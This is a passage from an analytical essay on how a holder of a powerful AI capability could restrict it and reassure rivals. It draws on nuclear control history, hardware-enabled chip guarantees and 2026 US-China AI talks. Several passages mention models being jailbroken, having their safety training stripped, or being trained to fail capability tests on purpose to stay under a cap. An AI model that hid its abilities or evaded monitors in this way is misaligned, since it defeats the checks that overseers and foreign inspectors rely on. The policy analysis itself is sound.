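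Giving everyone the capability can restore the balance only if defenders first have a long enough head start to make repairs. If they repaired half of the remaining flaws every month, 25% would remain after two months and less than 1% after seven, which is about how long an open-weight model took to match Mythos Preview. If they took a year to repair half, 67% would remain after seven months.

Faster repairs can help defenders more than a longer head start, and developers can speed them up by paying for engineers and by writing fixes as well as reporting flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours and expose fewer of their systems to the internet. Many volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot work at that speed without help. Old equipment must be replaced or isolated, which can take years,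 so a head start of a few months does little to protect it.

The developer also has to choose when the head start ends. Once attackers have an equivalent model, restricting the original mostly holds back defenders. But a rival may match the model in secret or steal it, and the developer could then keep restricting it for months after that had stopped being useful. Each stronger model can also find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders will need a new head start every time.

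Attackers look for the weakest target, so a programme that gives the model only to large companies for defence leaves hospitals, small firms and foreign networks exposed. But every additional organisation is another place where someone could misuse the model or let an outsider in. If each organisation had an independent 0.1% chance of such a failure during the head start, the chance of at least one would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 63% with 1,000. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own computers and monitoring its use, or by giving small organisations the repairs without the model.

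The choice of who gets early access also has to be fair, because access is valuable for reasons besides defence. A bank with the model may become safer than its competitors, and a developer could favour its own customers. A government with early access could use a flaw for spying before letting anyone repair it. This is a particular problem for Zuckerberg, who wants individuals to be able to check their government but would give the government the strongest models first. A head start would protect the public better if people outside the government and the developer could see which flaws the early users had found and confirm that someone was repairing them.

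## Can a holder keep a capability restricted without alarming everyone else?

A government that gets the strongest AI models first can promise to use them only for defence. But a government planning to attack would make the same promise, and there may be nothing to stop the holder from changing its mind later. This commitment problem can lead a rival to attack early. To reassure its rivals, a holder usually has to give up something it cannot easily take back, in a way that outsiders can check.

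### International control of the bomb

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, oversaw the plan, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. Their report, published in March, rejected a simple ban with inspections because a reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, so inspectors would have had to work out what its owners intended.

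The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. If inspectors found a government running its own enrichment plant, they would know it had broken the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would know its rivals could seize the ones on theirs.

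Under this plan the United States would have given up its lead in stages, and the report left open when American bomb production would stop. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June, made it stricter. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto in the Security Council. The Americans would dispose of their bombs only once the control system was working.

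Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then settle the details of inspection. Each plan left the other side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets were secretly building their own bombs, and Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its arsenal before it could check for such work.

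Trading many small concessions might have reduced the risk to each side, but even a survey of Soviet uranium could have endangered the Soviet Union. American planners had poor maps of Soviet industry, and inspectors could have shown them what to bomb. Giving up the veto would also have left Moscow unable to block decisions by a Security Council in which the United States had more support. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the two sides never reached an agreement.

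Perhaps no version of the Baruch Plan would have succeeded. Stalin's crash programme was already under way, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini in the middle of the talks. Congress then banned the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain. So the failure shows how hard it is to agree on the order in which to disarm, but it doesn't prove that international control could never work.

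### Bohr's case for openness

In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Moscow that the atomic bomb project existed and to discuss control before anyone had a bomb or a monopoly to give up. He did not propose handing over the design. He argued that the Soviets would learn of the project anyway, and would be more suspicious of a later offer if their allies had hidden the project from them. Churchill was hostile and Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but in September they agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr wasn't leaking information.

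Bohr was right that the secret would not last, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. In a 1950 open letter to the United Nations, he went further and called for an "open world" in which people and information could cross borders freely. A holder that accepted this would lose the ability to surprise its rivals and probably some of its lead time. In return, foreign scientists and journalists, as well as official inspectors, could check its claims.

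Openness would have been a much greater sacrifice for the Soviet Union than for the United States, because Stalin's government relied on secrecy to control its own people. Openness also solves only part of the problem, since a rival that can confirm it is falling behind has more reason to worry.

### A restriction that most countries accepted

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. All other members promise never to get them. About 190 countries have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

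The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries without the bomb some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check these countries' nuclear sites. The treaty also recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Some countries, such as Japan and West Germany, also had American protection. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and in 2026 nine had it. The treaty is not the only reason, because alliances and the cost of a programme also deterred countries.

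The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up much less than its other members. They must not give nuclear weapons to anyone else, but they do not have to accept the inspections required of the other members, though all five have volunteered some civilian sites. Inspections therefore reassure the other members about one another but reveal little about what the five might do. The five were also rivals, so a small country that feared one of them could turn to another. The other members' acceptance of the treaty is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a monopoly.

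Inspection has also failed. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, mostly by working at sites it had not declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider powers afterwards, but a country can still leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complain that the five nuclear powers it recognises have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has set a date for giving up its remaining warheads. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has joined it. Another complaint is that Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a member, in 2025. The board of the International Atomic Energy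 Agency had, however, just found Iran in breach of its obligations.

Ukraine's experience is the clearest warning that promises of restraint can be broken. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, though it had never had the codes to fire them, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised in writing to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

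### Promising not to use an AI lead

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convincingly promise rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. A penalty that would hurt the country today might matter little once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The people who made the promise might also leave office, or come to like having so much power.

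A government can often prove it is serious by accepting a loss that a bluffer would not accept. Patell and Guest show that this fails here because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, as it gets the chance to dominate everyone later. It would therefore gladly accept the same loss. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise works better.

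In the earlier example of a rising state, A could get 7 from a war next year and 5 from an equal split. It would have no reason to fight if attacking meant losing a deposit worth more than 2. But if AI made both the prize and the costs of war ten times as large, A would gain 20 by fighting, and the deposit would have to be worth more than 20 to deter it.

A holder gives up almost nothing by engaging in diplomacy, so rivals discount it. Patell and Guest still see some use in regular meetings, where American officials can point to shared benefits, such as cures for diseases, and find out whether rivals believe their assurances. Repeated contact also gives rivals some evidence about whether American intentions are changing. However, Washington may learn too late that its assurances have failed.

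**Limits written into AI systems** could provide stronger reassurance. Developers already publish model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. They could add a rule requiring respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. The owner could delete such a rule, so it would be a modest signal. It would become a guarantee if every American model always obeyed it and nobody could remove it.

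Nobody knows how to build that guarantee. Users still get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone with a model's weights can easily undo much of its safety training. A model that refused to attack anyone might still help with research that led to a new weapon, or help to build a successor without the rule. Rivals would have to verify the limits on every model they knew about and confirm that no secret models existed. A permanent rule would also be dangerous, because people could not correct a mistake in it, and someone could use the same technique to make a malicious rule permanent.

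Rules inside institutions would make it harder for a few officials to use AI weapons on their own. The Pentagon keeps its most secret technology in Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can exempt some of them from normal reporting to Congress, so that only a handful of members and staff learn about them. Patell and Guest suggest ending that exemption for weapons designed with the help of AI. They also suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike.

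The wording of any legal limit would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and end within an hour, so similar wording could miss it. Covert action is another gap, since a president can keep most of Congress uninformed about it, perhaps permanently.

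Foreign governments could read these laws but could not verify that a secret programme followed them. They might also doubt that Congress would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. New rules about AI weapons might also lead them to think such weapons were coming, which could speed up the race.

Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas rely less on trust. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. That country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. Outsiders could count the chips held there, but they would also have to be sure that the United States didn't have enough at home to do without them. The United States might also be strong enough to seize the chips back. Patell and Guest think it is very unlikely to agree to anything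 like this today. They also think that if rivals were certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, reassuring them might take both many policies at once and technical breakthroughs.

### Building the promise into chips

Chips could enforce some promises automatically. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss putting each advanced AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitors the chip. This processor could report how much computing power went into training a model, or block a job that broke an agreed rule. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a monitoring processor, and the chip would work only when both processors allowed it.

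Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, inspectors would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of catching at least one. That offers some protection against a large secret project. But a thief might need only one altered chip to copy a model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it.

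With such chips, or in some cases without them, states could limit how far any one of them got ahead.

| What states would limit | How they could check | How a lead could still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Monitoring processors on the chips | Better methods get more from the same computing power |
| Total computing power in data centres | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | Better methods, again |
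| Measured capability | Agreed tests of each model | Hiding abilities from the tests, or running more copies |
| Size of armed forces | Ordinary surveillance and inspection | Hacking and better planning, which need no new weapons |

A cap on capability would address rivals' fears most directly, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could measure capability well enough. Most tests are designed for developers who want a high score, but a developer under a cap would want a low one and might train its model to fail on purpose. The tests would have to work even against a government trying to defeat them. Caps on computing power are easier to check, but they would become less effective at limiting a lead if AI itself kept finding better methods.

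States could also share access to leading models. The leader's model would run on a rival's own chips, with its weights kept secret and its safeguards in place. The rival could use the model privately, and the leader could not switch it off. American allies lacked that protection in June 2026, when they lost access to Anthropic's models within hours. The leader would give up much of the advantage of having a model its rivals lack, though Aarne and Petrie note that the leader could charge for access.

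A more drastic option is a mutual veto, which would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would seldom use it, and that countries falling behind could use the threat to negotiate. But if armies came to depend on this computing power, disabling the enemy's at the start of a war would be a strong opening move. The veto could then create a first-strike advantage, which makes peaceful bargains hard to keep.

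A leader and its rivals would want different guarantees. The leader would rather promise not to threaten anyone's survival and keep the rest of its advantage. Its rivals would rather keep the gap small, because they can't know which weapons a much more advanced country might invent. Rivals also have more bargaining power before the gap opens, so Aarne and Petrie think they may press for limits early. But the chips are not ready for early limits. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, and states would also have to deal with the chips already in use.

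### Sharing the project or sharing the benefits

Countries could instead develop the most advanced AI together and ban work on it elsewhere. This resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, and Aarne and Petrie call it "a significant political ask". Each member would give up its own leading projects. Its scientists could see what the joint project was doing, but the member would still need a way to check that nobody was running a secret project.

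Uranium enrichment is a smaller precedent. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, still supplies fuel for power stations. None of the three has used it to build a bomb or dominate the others. But in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme. A joint project can reassure its members and still leak technology to outsiders. It can also frighten the countries it excludes, because they still face a monopoly even though several countries share it.

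Holders can share a capability's benefits without sharing the capability itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off, which gives them less reason to build enrichment plants that could also make material for bombs. The owner of a leading AI model could similarly give other countries new medicines, software repairs or a share of its profits, and those countries could easily check that they were receiving them.

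A holder can share what the capability produces, such as new drugs, without sharing the capability itself. This gives other countries some of its absolute value, while the holder keeps its positional value, the advantage it has over them. Other countries would be better off and might resent the holder less. But a cancer drug will not make a government that fears for its nuclear deterrent feel much safer, and that government may worry that the holder could stop the supply.

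### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed in writing to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents. In May the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first dialogue took place shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

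Both governments published lists of what they agreed during that visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which includes a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's wording, which is almost the same except that it refers to "super intelligence". The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. None of these commitments limits what either country may build or how it may use what it builds.

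Other supposed commitments rest on officials' statements. Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

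On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control, which is a proposal rather than a joint commitment. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

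Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but his account contains nothing that either country could check. Even if both kept the promise, either could still exploit a lead, because a human could order the attack. The promise or the incident channel might prevent a war that began with a machine's mistake. Meanwhile, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations. Beijing probably saw those restrictions as better evidence of American intentions than anything Bessent said.

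### Fear abroad and abuse at home

A measure that reassures foreign governments may do nothing to reassure the holder's own citizens. Even if China could verify that American AI would never attack it, an American president could still use the same AI against Congress.

| Measure | Fear among states | Abuse at home |
|---|---|---|
| International ownership or a joint project | Reduces it among members, if they can rule out secret projects | Helps only if no member government can take control |
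| Openness | Reduces false alarms | Helps, because citizens can look too |
| A treaty like the one on nuclear weapons | Reduces fear of new holders but not of existing ones | Does nothing |
| Diplomatic promises | Reduce it slightly | Do nothing |
| Limits written into AI systems | Reduce it if outsiders can verify them | Help only if they also cover domestic abuse |
| Oversight by a legislature | Reduces it slightly | Helps most, if the legislature can enforce its decisions |
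| Caps on computing power or capability | Reduce it if outsiders can verify them | Do little |
| Shared access to leading models | Reduces it if the leader cannot withdraw access | Helps if courts and legislatures get access as well as governments |
| Shared benefits | Do little | Do nothing |
| The US-China incident channel | Reduces the risk of accidents but not fear of a monopoly | Does nothing |

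Some measures could make the holders less dangerous to each other but more dangerous to everyone else. If Washington and Beijing jointly controlled every advanced AI chip, they might have less to fear from each other. But they could also cut off a foreign rival's or domestic opponent's access to chips, in the kind of bargain Orwell expected the nuclear powers to reach. A joint project accountable only to its member governments carries the same risk.

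Legislative oversight is among the best protections against a president who wants to use AI to seize power. It also makes a surprise attack abroad harder to launch, because the president cannot act alone. But foreign governments cannot sit in on secret hearings, and they may fear that the legislature would approve the attack. Chips that report to foreign inspectors could supply some of the evidence those governments lack, if the same reports also went to domestic courts and legislators.
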